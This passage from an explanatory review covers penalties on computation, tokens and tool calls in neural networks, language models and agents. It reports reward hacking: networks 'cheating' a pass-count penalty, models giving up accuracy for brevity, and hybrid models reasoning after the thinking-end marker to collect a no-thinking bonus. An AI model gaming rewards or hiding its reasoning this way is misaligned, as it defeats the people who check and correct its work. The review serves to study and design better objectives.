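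One task was to determine whether a list of 64 entries contained an odd number of ones. A network that made a single pass got almost 40 percent wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With extra passes and a penalty $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 percent. When the task was sorting numbers, the error fell from about 12 to about 6 percent, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Results depended heavily on $\tau$, and Graves had no principled way to choose it unless computation and error had a common unit, such as money.

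In a footnote, Graves describes another version that treated each of the unit's numbers as a probability of stopping and penalized the expected number of passes. Networks learned to "cheat" by setting the first number just below the stopping threshold and the next ones to zero until the final pass. Suppose that the first number is 0.98 and the network makes ten passes. The expected number is then $0.98\times1+0.02\times10=1.18$, so the penalty covers only about one pass. The answer was an average weighted by the same probabilities, so the first pass should have dominated it, but the networks made their final values large enough to dominate instead.

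These networks acquired the loophole through training, which repeatedly adjusted them in whatever direction lowered the loss, rather than by searching for it while they ran. The charge applied to the networks' passes, not to the computation used in training. The self-protection argument assumes that the search for loopholes happens within the thinking that the agent is charged for. A charge on that thinking does not slow a search that happens during training. Kinniment lists the role of training computation among the questions still to study.

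In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) argue that minimizing the number of steps, subject to good performance, is "not necessarily a good objective". They instead penalize a network for departing from a distribution of stopping times whose average the designer chooses. On the odd-or-even task, networks with a target average of ten steps settled at about three, and the only target that made them fail was roughly one step. After training on lists with up to 48 entries to count, the networks were almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, where networks trained by Graves's method did no better than chance. They used about five steps on these longer lists, nearly twice as many as on the original task. A penalty that allows extra steps on unfamiliar problems seems to have helped, although this is one artificial task.

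*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's theory to language models by training them with a reward based on the value of computation.

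## Language models charged for the tokens they write

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model runs its network once for every token it writes, so the number of tokens roughly measures both computation and waiting time. Researchers who want models to think less therefore usually count tokens as the cost.

Many of these tokens belong to the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which are often longer than the problem needs. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 53 models simple tasks such as adding and sorting numbers. Phi-4, an ordinary model, got 79 percent right with about 380 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model of the same size, got 70 percent right with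 about 6,800. But Srivastava and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 72 to 44 percent when reasoning models were limited to 1,024 tokens, presumably because many answers were unfinished.

The alternative is to train the model to write less. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each problem several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A length penalty is a deduction from the score for each token. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer of $L$ tokens is

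$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-c\,L,$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the charge per token. The charge puts a price on thinking, as in Kinniment's proposal, and there is no success floor.

### Accuracy traded for shorter answers

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with this reward and a penalty of 0.005 per token. A right answer offsets the penalty for 200 tokens, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth two tokens. They tested the model on four sets of school mathematics problems. After 50 training steps, its average answer length on GSM8K had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 percent.

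The model's average reward on GSM8K rose from $0.539-0.005\times78.4=0.147$ at the start to $0.356-0.005\times29.4=0.209$ after 50 steps. Writing 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 to the reward, more than the 0.183 it lost when accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points. The last three columns below give the same calculation for each set.

| Problems | Accuracy, start to step 50 | Tokens, start to step 50 | Score at start | Score at step 30 | Score at step 50 |
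|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% to 35.6% | 78.4 to 29.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% to 54.3% | 40.1 to 16.6 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% to 83.9% | 41.3 to 17.7 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% to 8.1% | 97.3 to 39.5 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

On MultiArith, the easiest set, the model's score fell over training, because it lost 13.9 points for lower accuracy and gained only 11.8 for writing fewer tokens. It probably learned to be brief on problems where this raised its score, and then was also brief on MultiArith, where it didn't. On GSM-Hard the score was negative throughout, so a model that wrote nothing and got every problem wrong would have scored higher. A robot charged for every step has the same incentive to fail immediately.

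A success floor of 50 percent on GSM8K would have ruled out both later versions of the model. A lower charge could also have favoured the original, but the designer would have had to know how low to set it. The original scores higher than both later versions only if the charge is below about 0.0037 on GSM8K and about 0.0008 on GSM-Hard.

This was a single run with one small model, and Xie and colleagues included it to show that a plain length penalty is not enough. There was also little to cut, since 78 tokens is already short for a solution to a word problem.

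For one of their own methods, they adjusted the penalty on written reasoning steps automatically during training. The model in this method can replace some written steps with latent ones, which are vectors that it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. They wanted at least 73 percent of the steps to be latent, so after each batch of problems they raised the penalty if the share was below 73 percent and lowered it if the share was above. The share in training settled at about 70 percent.

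A designer could enforce a success floor in the same way, by using the reward $\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-L$ and raising the weight $\lambda$ whenever accuracy is below the floor. But the floor would apply only to average accuracy on the training problems, so the model could still do badly on rare, difficult ones.

### A limit with no charge below it

*DLER* ("Doing Length Penalty Right"; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier length penalties reduced accuracy mainly because of weaknesses in the training algorithm. Its own penalty is a simple cutoff. An answer of more than 4,000 tokens gets no reward, and length doesn't affect the reward below that limit. This is the deadline problem with tokens in place of steps, since training tries to maximize the chance of a right answer within 4,000 tokens. The model gains nothing by giving up accuracy to write 500 tokens instead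 of 3,900.

The usual training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Liu and colleagues found that a length limit interferes with this in three ways, and changed the algorithm to address each.

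The limit makes the rewards noisier because many answers score zero only for being unfinished. This makes the standard deviation of a problem's 16 rewards unreliable for scaling them. Accuracy on AIME, a competition for American school students, kept falling when training used that standard deviation, but started to recover after about 100 steps when training used one calculated over the whole batch of 512 problems.

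GRPO also ignores part of an update if it would change a token's probability too much. This safeguard often affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning, so training tended to narrow the model to a few ways of solving problems. Raising the threshold for increases in probability let training make these words more likely when they helped.

The last difficulty is that the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because the answers were too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40 percent of the problems. The training procedure discarded both kinds of problem and drew new ones to fill the batch.

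The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model.

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

Average length fell by 69 percent for the 7B model and by 77 percent for a 1.5B model, which also became more accurate on all five sets. Much of the reduction came from failed attempts. Before training, the 7B model's wrong answers on AIME averaged 736 steps of reasoning, three times the 245 for its right answers. After training, the averages were 131 and 108. The 7B model started with plenty of reasoning to cut, whereas the small Llama model had almost none.

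The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the original model had not had this extra training on 40,000 mathematics problems, which may have added accuracy that hides a loss from the limit. A test on Nemotron-8B, a stronger model that had less to learn from public problems, supports this. Its answers became 55 percent shorter, but its accuracy fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent on AIME and from 95.4 to 95.0 percent on MATH, with small gains on the other sets. Liu and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights and scaling them to 70 percent of their size. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7 percent, and answers were still 46 percent shorter than the original model's.

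They also tried a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the model already solved more than half the time. This made the 7B model's answers about another 10 percent shorter, but accuracy on AIME dropped to 53.9 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so neither this drop nor the one for Nemotron-8B is firm evidence of a real loss in accuracy.

### A higher charge on easier problems

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, propose the Adaptive Length Penalty, which charges more per token on problems that the model usually solves. The model answers each problem $K$ times during training. If a share $\hat p$ of those answers is right, the reward for an answer of length $L$ is

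$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta\,L\,\max\!\left(\hat p,\tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

The charge on a problem that the model always solves is four times the charge on one that it solves a quarter of the time. The minimum of $1/K$ means that tokens still cost something on a problem the model never solves. (The published formula uses one letter for both the answer's length and a constant that rescales it, so the units of $L$ are unclear.)

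In the main experiments, $\beta$ was one ten-millionth. Even if $L$ counts individual tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens loses at most 0.001, while a correct answer earns 1. Such a small charge can still have a large effect because GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer to an easy problem is right, the rewards differ only by length, and the division scales these tiny differences up to a typical size of about 1. If even one answer is wrong, the difference between right and wrong far outweighs the charge. In effect the model learns to put correctness before brevity, much like Kolobov and colleagues' planner, which compares steps only among the plans most likely to reach the goal.

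The same arithmetic also applies when every answer is wrong. The rewards again differ only by length, so the division cancels the reduction in the length penalty for hard problems. Training then pushes the model to write less on the problems where it most needs to think. The division also cancels $\beta$, though it can't do so completely in practice. When Xiang and colleagues made $\beta$ ten times smaller for another model, its answers on the MATH-500 problems averaged 1,063 tokens instead of 679.

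The penalty cut token use by about half overall for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On MATH-500, average length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, and accuracy went from 81 to 80 percent. On AIME, length fell from 3,906 to 2,254, and accuracy went from 22 to 24 percent. The trained model used about 5.4 times as many tokens on the hardest 30 percent of problems as on the easiest 30 percent, compared with 2.4 times for the original.

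These tests stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 on AIME, so many of its answers must have been cut off. Liu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens, and another 1.5-billion-parameter model used nearly 17,000 per AIME problem. The penalty makes a model much better at working within a tight limit, but these results don't show that it matches the original model under a higher limit. Xiang and colleagues also tested only mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

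### What shorter reasoning leaves out

People read chains of thought to check answers and find where a model went wrong. A charge on tokens doesn't account for what these readers lose when the reasoning gets shorter. Xiang and colleagues came closest to measuring this loss. They counted words and phrases that usually signal a particular kind of reasoning, before and after training.

| Kind of reasoning | Count per answer before | Count per answer after | Share kept |
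|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring ("suppose") | 82.9 | 43.2 | 52% |
| Repeating earlier text | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% |
| Setting up the problem ("given that") | 17.1 | 7.9 | 46% |
| Planning ("first") | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Backtracking ("wait") | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Checking ("verify") | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% |

The answers shrank to 49 percent of their original length. Most kinds of reasoning shrank roughly in proportion, but backtracking and checking shrank more. Readers don't need repeated sentences, but a deleted check may have been their best evidence that a step was right.

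Word counts are weak evidence of how well readers can follow an argument, though. A model can check a result without writing "verify", and a short argument may be easier to follow than a long one full of false starts. A direct test would be to give people the long and short versions and count the mistakes they find in each.

The loss to readers is clearer in the main method of Xie and colleagues, which also uses latent steps. The reward for a right answer falls with the number of written tokens, and the model can avoid writing some of them by compressing up to five at a time into one latent step. For Llama-3.2-1B, written reasoning became 58 percent shorter, while average accuracy over the four sets of problems fell from 56.9 to 54.1 percent. The method does save time, because one latent step takes the place of several written ones. But nobody can read a latent step, so the saving in tokens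 overstates the saving in computation and comes partly at the reader's expense. The model mostly keeps numbers in writing, which helps anyone who wants to check the arithmetic. (Tool calls are another way to move work out of the token count.)

### Reasoning outside the marked section

Many reasoning models write their thinking between two markers and then write a solution for the user. Hybrid models can also leave the marked section empty and answer directly. Several training methods encourage this by rewarding a correct answer more if it has no marked thinking. A program counts a reply as non-thinking if its first token is the marker that ends the thinking section.

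Under that rule, the model can still reason at length after the marker. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, tested a model from the first stage of AutoThink, a method of this kind, on AIME 2024. Its thinking replies averaged 11,976 tokens and its non-thinking replies 10,845, only 9 percent fewer. If the model tended to skip the thinking section on easier problems, part of that difference would be due to the problems being easier. In one example, the model closes the thinking section at once, reasons for a long time with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", writes the closing marker a second time, and then gives the right answer. It still earns the bonus for not thinking.

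AdaptThink, another method, sets the same token limit for all non-thinking replies. But a model may need fewer tokens to think through an easy problem than to write out the plain solution to a hard one, so a single limit either allows hidden reasoning on easy problems or rejects plain solutions to hard ones.

Thinking-Based Non-Thinking sets a separate limit for each problem on the length of replies without thinking. During training, the model answers the same problem several times, and some replies usually include a marked thinking section. The solution after that section should contain little further reasoning, since the thinking is already done. Gan and colleagues set the limit at twice the average length of these solutions. If they average 300 tokens, a non-thinking reply may have up to 600. If no reply used the thinking section, the limit is usually 1,000 tokens.

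| Reply | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a marked thinking section | 1 | 0 |
| Without one, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Without one, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

On five sets of competition-level problems, the method used about half as many tokens as the original models and was more accurate. On every set, fewer than 10 percent of the replies counted as non-thinking contained hidden reasoning.

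The reward still allows the model to give up accuracy. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $t$ if it thinks and $q$ if it answers directly. Thinking earns $t$ on average, and answering directly within the limit earns $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$. Answering directly is therefore better whenever

$$q>\frac{1+t}{3}.$$

If thinking succeeds 90 percent of the time, the model does better by answering directly even if that succeeds only 65 percent of the time. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so other effects of the training must have outweighed this incentive. A designer who needs 90 percent accuracy can't rely on those effects.

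The model can also raise its own limit by writing longer solutions after the thinking section. Training doesn't directly encourage this, because a long solution raises the limit for other replies and gets no extra reward itself. But if solutions got longer for some other reason, the limit would still rise.

### Gains that depend on the thinking mode

Reasoning can also move into the answer itself even when the reward doesn't favour brevity. Some developers train hybrid models only in their no-thinking mode, hoping for better answers that are still fast. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined where the improvement comes from when there is no penalty for tokens. Both use the term "thinking leakage" for gains that come from reasoning the model could already do in its thinking mode.

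In *Thinking Leakage* (September 2026), Liu and Honavar audited three models on 120 competition problems after three kinds of training: reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on example solutions, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. To detect leakage, they recorded activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations in no-thinking mode from the average in thinking mode to get a direction from no-thinking to thinking. Training in no-thinking mode usually moved the activations in this direction, and moved them further in versions that had gained more accuracy.

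That is only a correlation, so they changed the activations directly, a technique called activation steering. They first pushed the untrained models towards thinking while they wrote in no-thinking mode. The best push for each model reproduced between 92 and 110 percent of the accuracy gain of its best trained version. They then took trained models and removed the shift that training had caused. The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that disappears:

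$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy with the shift removed}}{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy before training}}.$$

Suppose that training raises accuracy from 20 to 45 percent, and removing the shift lowers it to 32 percent. The ratio is then $13/25$, or 52 percent. In the nine trained versions that improved and moved towards thinking, the ratio ranged from 42 to 79 percent.

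Liu and Honavar have good evidence that their interventions did not lower accuracy simply by damaging the network. Similar pushes in a random direction made almost no difference. Two trained versions had become worse and shifted away from thinking, and reversing that shift improved them. Removing the shift made the models repeat themselves more, but 91 percent of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers looked only at replies that ended normally.

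The exact percentages are less certain than the causal claim because they depend on one direction, measured at one layer of each network, and leakage may also occur through other routes. Liu and Honavar acknowledge that the remaining gain isn't necessarily a new ability. Steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning words per point of accuracy as training did, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the effects of training.

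In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. With thinking off, the largest model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, its average reply grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. With thinking on, the original model scored 74 percent, and the models' replies averaged at least 16,000 tokens. After the training, someone who turned thinking off to save time would wait for almost three times as many tokens as before, though still fewer than half as many as with thinking on.

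To test the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced part of the trained model's activations while it wrote. They chose the part that best separated the two modes and substituted the original model's values for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1 to 24.4 percent, compared with 18.9 for the original model, so 75 percent of the gain disappeared. Replies also shrank from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Replacing a random part of the same size removed none of the gain, and replacing the part that varied most removed 22 percent. Each test used only two answers per problem, so the 75 percent is a rough estimate.

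In another experiment, they exaggerated the changes that training had made to the weights. With the changes tripled, 51 percent of replies contained the marker that ends a thinking section, although the models hadn't opened one. Across the exaggerated versions, the marker typically came 91 percent of the way through a reply, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. Accuracy peaked at 72 percent, below the 74 percent that the original model achieved by thinking. One would expect this if training had mostly made an existing ability easier to use.

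The reward seems to explain the drift. When the original model answered the same question several times, its right answers resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than its wrong ones did. Reinforcement learning favours right answers at every step, so even a slight difference can add up. Charging for every token in the reply would counteract the drift, but charging only for tokens in the marked thinking section would have no effect, because that section is already empty.

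## Agents that pass work to tools, other models and people

A length penalty covers only the tokens that a model writes itself. If the model can send a question to a search engine, or a whole problem to another model, it can write fewer tokens while a helper does the work. Developers can count that work by adding a penalty for each call or for the resources the helper uses.

### A charge on each tool call

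Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, set out to train models to reach the right answer with as few tool calls as possible. They count calls because this is simple and works for any tool. The definition makes a right answer a strict condition, but the training reward replaces the condition with a product:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\times r_{\text{calls}}.$$

In the version that uses GRPO, let $m$ be the number of calls in an attempt and $n$ the fewest calls in any right answer that the model has found to the same question. If $n$ is at least 1, then

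$$r_{\text{calls}}=\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right).$$

When $n=1$, a right answer earns 1 with one call, 0.87 with two, and 0.59 with four. A second formula applies when $n=0$. With a limit of four calls, it gives a right answer 1 with no calls and 0.87 with one.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms instead of multiplying them, and the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong. Multiplying removes that incentive because a wrong answer earns zero. But the model can still gain by giving up some accuracy. A single lucky guess without a search is enough to set $n$ to zero for a question. Suppose this has happened, and one search raises the chance of a right answer from 80 to 90 percent. The average reward is then $0.9\times0.87=0.78$ with the search and 0.80 without it.

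The table compares models trained with and without the charge. PPO is another training algorithm, and with it the charge always uses the formula for $n=0$. NQ and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions.

| Model, algorithm and tool | Test | Accuracy without charge | Accuracy with charge | Calls without charge | Calls with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO, search | NQ | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
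| 7B, PPO, search | HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 3B, PPO, search | NQ | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3B, GRPO, search | NQ | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 7B, GRPO, code | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The 7B models made far fewer calls with almost no loss, while one of the 3B models lost nearly five points. In the search experiments, the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the penalty on calls may not account for the whole reduction in calls.

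The number of calls can fall this much without hurting accuracy because many calls achieve nothing. *ToolGate* (2026) asked agents that work with images and text for their best answer just before and after each call. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8 percent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9 percent of the time.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model trained with PPO wrote a more informative query, and the one trained with GRPO answered from memory. Responses also got shorter during training, so the models didn't simply replace calls with longer reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found instead that the strongest agents made fewer calls but thought for longer before each one. A penalty on calls alone would miss that extra thinking. It would also miss that when an agent answers from memory, the user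 loses a source to check and some assurance that the answer is up to date.

### When the agent stops calling

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented this method on three newer models and tested them on GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools. Calls fell by 39 to 50 percent, and success stayed within a point of the original models' rates. The results were worse on simpler questions that the models had not trained for. On HotpotQA, the smallest model's average number of calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8, and its accuracy fell from 45 to 31 percent.

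After 300 training steps, the largest model had almost completely stopped making calls, averaging 0.01 per attempt, so Ye and colleagues had to test an earlier version. They attribute the collapse to the moving target $n$, which falls as the model makes fewer calls, and to GRPO, which can't learn from the penalty on calls once every attempt at a question makes the same number. They were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent replication would be useful, but *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that strong penalties can destabilize training.

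Their remedy fixes the target before training starts. A judge model reads a successful run of each task, estimates the number of calls $B$ that the task needs, and lists the evidence that a good run should find. The cost of an attempt is

$$u=\frac{\text{calls}+\text{repeated calls}}{B}+(1-\text{share of the evidence found}).$$

A correct answer made without any calls has a cost of 1, the same as an attempt that makes all $B$ calls and finds all the evidence. The cost therefore includes an answer's lack of support as well as its calls. On GAIA, the largest model's success rate rose from 51 to 57 percent while its calls fell by half. The middle-sized model still lost accuracy on all four sets of simpler questions. On GAIA, the judge labelled as necessary 21 percent of the calls that this model had stopped making.

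More than half of the middle-sized model's saving came from attempts that had used up the limit of 20 calls, and nearly all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' reward doesn't target this waste, because a wrong answer gets zero reward whether it took one call or 20. Counting steps only in successful runs likewise ignores the calls made in failed ones.

Prompting a model to make fewer calls works less well than training it to. When Ye and colleagues put a call budget in the prompt, the middle-sized model's success rate fell from 40 to 35 percent and it made slightly more calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts cut useful and useless calls alike. In one model, accuracy fell 2.5 times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones. *AdaTIR* (2026) instead trains with a larger penalty for calls on easy tasks, much as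 the Adaptive Length Penalty does for tokens.

### Charging for the helpers' work

These methods count a call to a calculator the same as a call to a large language model, although the second may cost thousands of times more. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) counts the resources used by the tools and models toward the agent's cost. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Orchestrator to divide work among web search, a code interpreter and other language models, including GPT-5.

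Each attempt gets separate scores for its outcome, its cost, its elapsed time, and how often it used each tool. The cost includes both Orchestrator's tokens and its helpers', at providers' prices. The method rescales each score across the attempts at a task, so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. If three attempts cost 5, 10 and 25 cents, their cost scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. The reward for a successful attempt is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that represent the user's preferences, and a failed attempt earns zero.

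A cheap failure therefore can't score higher than an expensive success, but an unreliable plan can have a higher average score than a reliable one. Suppose outcome, money and time each have a weight of 1, and tool preferences have a weight of 0. A success earns 3 if it is the cheapest and fastest, and 1 if it is the most expensive and slowest. The cheapest, fastest plan averages 1.8 if it works 60 percent of the time, while the most expensive, slowest plan averages 0.95 if it works 95 percent of the time. Requiring a success rate of at least 90 percent would rule out the first plan.

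The table compares Orchestrator with GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, the model Orchestrator was trained from. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has difficult questions from many subjects, FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software functions. Money and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
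| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is the best evidence that the training helped, because both systems had the same helpers. Without training, Qwen3-8B sent much of its work to GPT-5. GPT-5 tended to choose the smaller GPT-5-mini, which saved money but lowered its scores. The 9.2 cents exclude the cost of training Orchestrator, so Orchestrator saves money overall only if people use it enough.

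Successors in 2026 report further gains. *SkillOrchestra* (2026), which chooses helpers using an explicit record of their skills, reports 84.3 percent accuracy at a cost of \$72.70, compared with 76.3 percent at \$92.70 for ToolOrchestra. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds parallel subtasks and penalizes both tool use and length. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also rewards plans for being complete and executable. Each system's developers ran their own comparisons.

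### One job measured in four ways

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which a main agent gave tasks to four helpers at once. Three finished in about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so the wait was about 12 minutes instead of 25. But two helpers each had to learn the same part of the code, and the main agent twice copied a helper's full transcript into its own context just to check on progress. Garg had no record of the cost of each call, so he couldn't say which of these wasted the most.

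This invented example has a similar structure. A job has three tasks that need 80,000 tokens each, and whoever does them must first read 60,000 tokens of existing code. The large model costs \$5 per million tokens and a small one \$0.50. All four plans meet the success floor, and for simplicity each token counts once.

| Plan | Elapsed minutes | Main agent's tokens | Total tokens | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
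| Main agent works alone | 25 | 300,000 | 300,000 | \$1.50 |
| Three large helpers at once | 13 | 30,000 | 450,000 | \$2.25 |
| One large helper | 26 | 10,000 | 310,000 | \$1.55 |
| One small helper | 40 | 50,000 | 650,000 | \$0.55 |

Each measure favours a different plan. Three large helpers save time but read the same code three times. The small helper is by far the cheapest, although it uses the most tokens because it makes mistakes and starts again. An agent whose cost counts only its own tokens chooses one large helper and reduces its measured cost by 97 percent, while the user waits a minute longer and pays five cents more. The helper is like the uncharged successor in the discussion of Kinniment's proposal, because its work adds nothing to the agent's measured cost.

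Garg argues that the main agent's tokens still matter because everything in its context competes for its attention later. They also cost money more than once, because a model rereads its context at every turn. A 30,000-token transcript that stays in context for 40 turns adds 1.2 million input tokens, or \$6 at full price.

Counting calls gives yet another ranking. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that, for contexts of similar size, runs with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much. But a charge per call would not reflect the saving when an agent requests five files in one turn, which takes five calls but only one rereading of the context.

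### More code for people to review

None of these measures includes the time of the person who checks the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how that time changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

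Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, an increase of about 1.46 times. They compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for company-wide changes in each month. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt AI. The pull requests also got larger, which is evidence against developers having split their work to reach the target.

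| Measure of reviewing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. That includes pull requests nobody reviewed; the number per reviewer that did get a human review grew about 1.6 times. The number of pull requests with no written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. Reviewers took on part of the extra work, and the rest went to automated tools.

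He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report a fall from 91 to 85 percent. If those rates apply to the same months as the averages above, each developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven, and coworkers may have spent time on those too. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a flat merge rate is weak evidence about quality because approval standards may have loosened, and reverts don't reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet.

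The company's spending on one AI tool also rose about twentyfold in nine months, from \$42 to \$856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. The target included neither this spending nor the reviewers' time.

Open-source projects, where many maintainers are volunteers, have less control over how many changes arrive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 percent of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they changed. Most closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This suggests maintainers often respond by checking less, though the study did not measure their hours.

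### When somebody else pays for the server

Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, also impose costs on the people who run websites. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. The increase came from crawlers that gather training data for AI. Wikimedia Commons alone holds 144 million media files (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*).

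Bandwidth understates the burden that crawlers place on Wikimedia. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia serves cheaply from stored copies near the reader. Crawlers also visit pages few people read, and those requests are more likely to go to the main data centre. In 2025 slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, bots account for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same traffic, a bot's page view produces about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The slides also describe constant disruption and a high workload for the staff who maintain the servers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects have similar trouble, and that suing, as some companies have done, isn't practical for them.

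A crawler can cause all this without being trained to reduce its cost. Its operator has little reason to limit requests because the host pays to answer them. An agent charged only for its own tokens, however, has an objective that rewards shifting work to a helper, even when its operator pays for both. The operator can correct this by charging the agent for the helper, as Su and colleagues do. The software company can likewise add its reviewers' time to its target, since it pays them.

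Charging an agent for everything its operator pays still leaves out costs to the website's host. Suppose a page request costs the operator 0.1 cents and the host 0.3 cents. An agent that minimizes the operator's bill makes the request whenever the page is worth more than 0.1 cents to the operator, even though the total cost is 0.4 cents. The operator could raise the agent's charge to 0.4 cents but would gain nothing from it. The host can change the operator's incentive by charging 0.3 cents per request, or it can limit or block the agent's requests, which may also shut out useful ones. A charge on tool calls can help hosts by accident, since an agent that makes half as many calls will probably request fewer pages.

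## Energy penalties in walking robots

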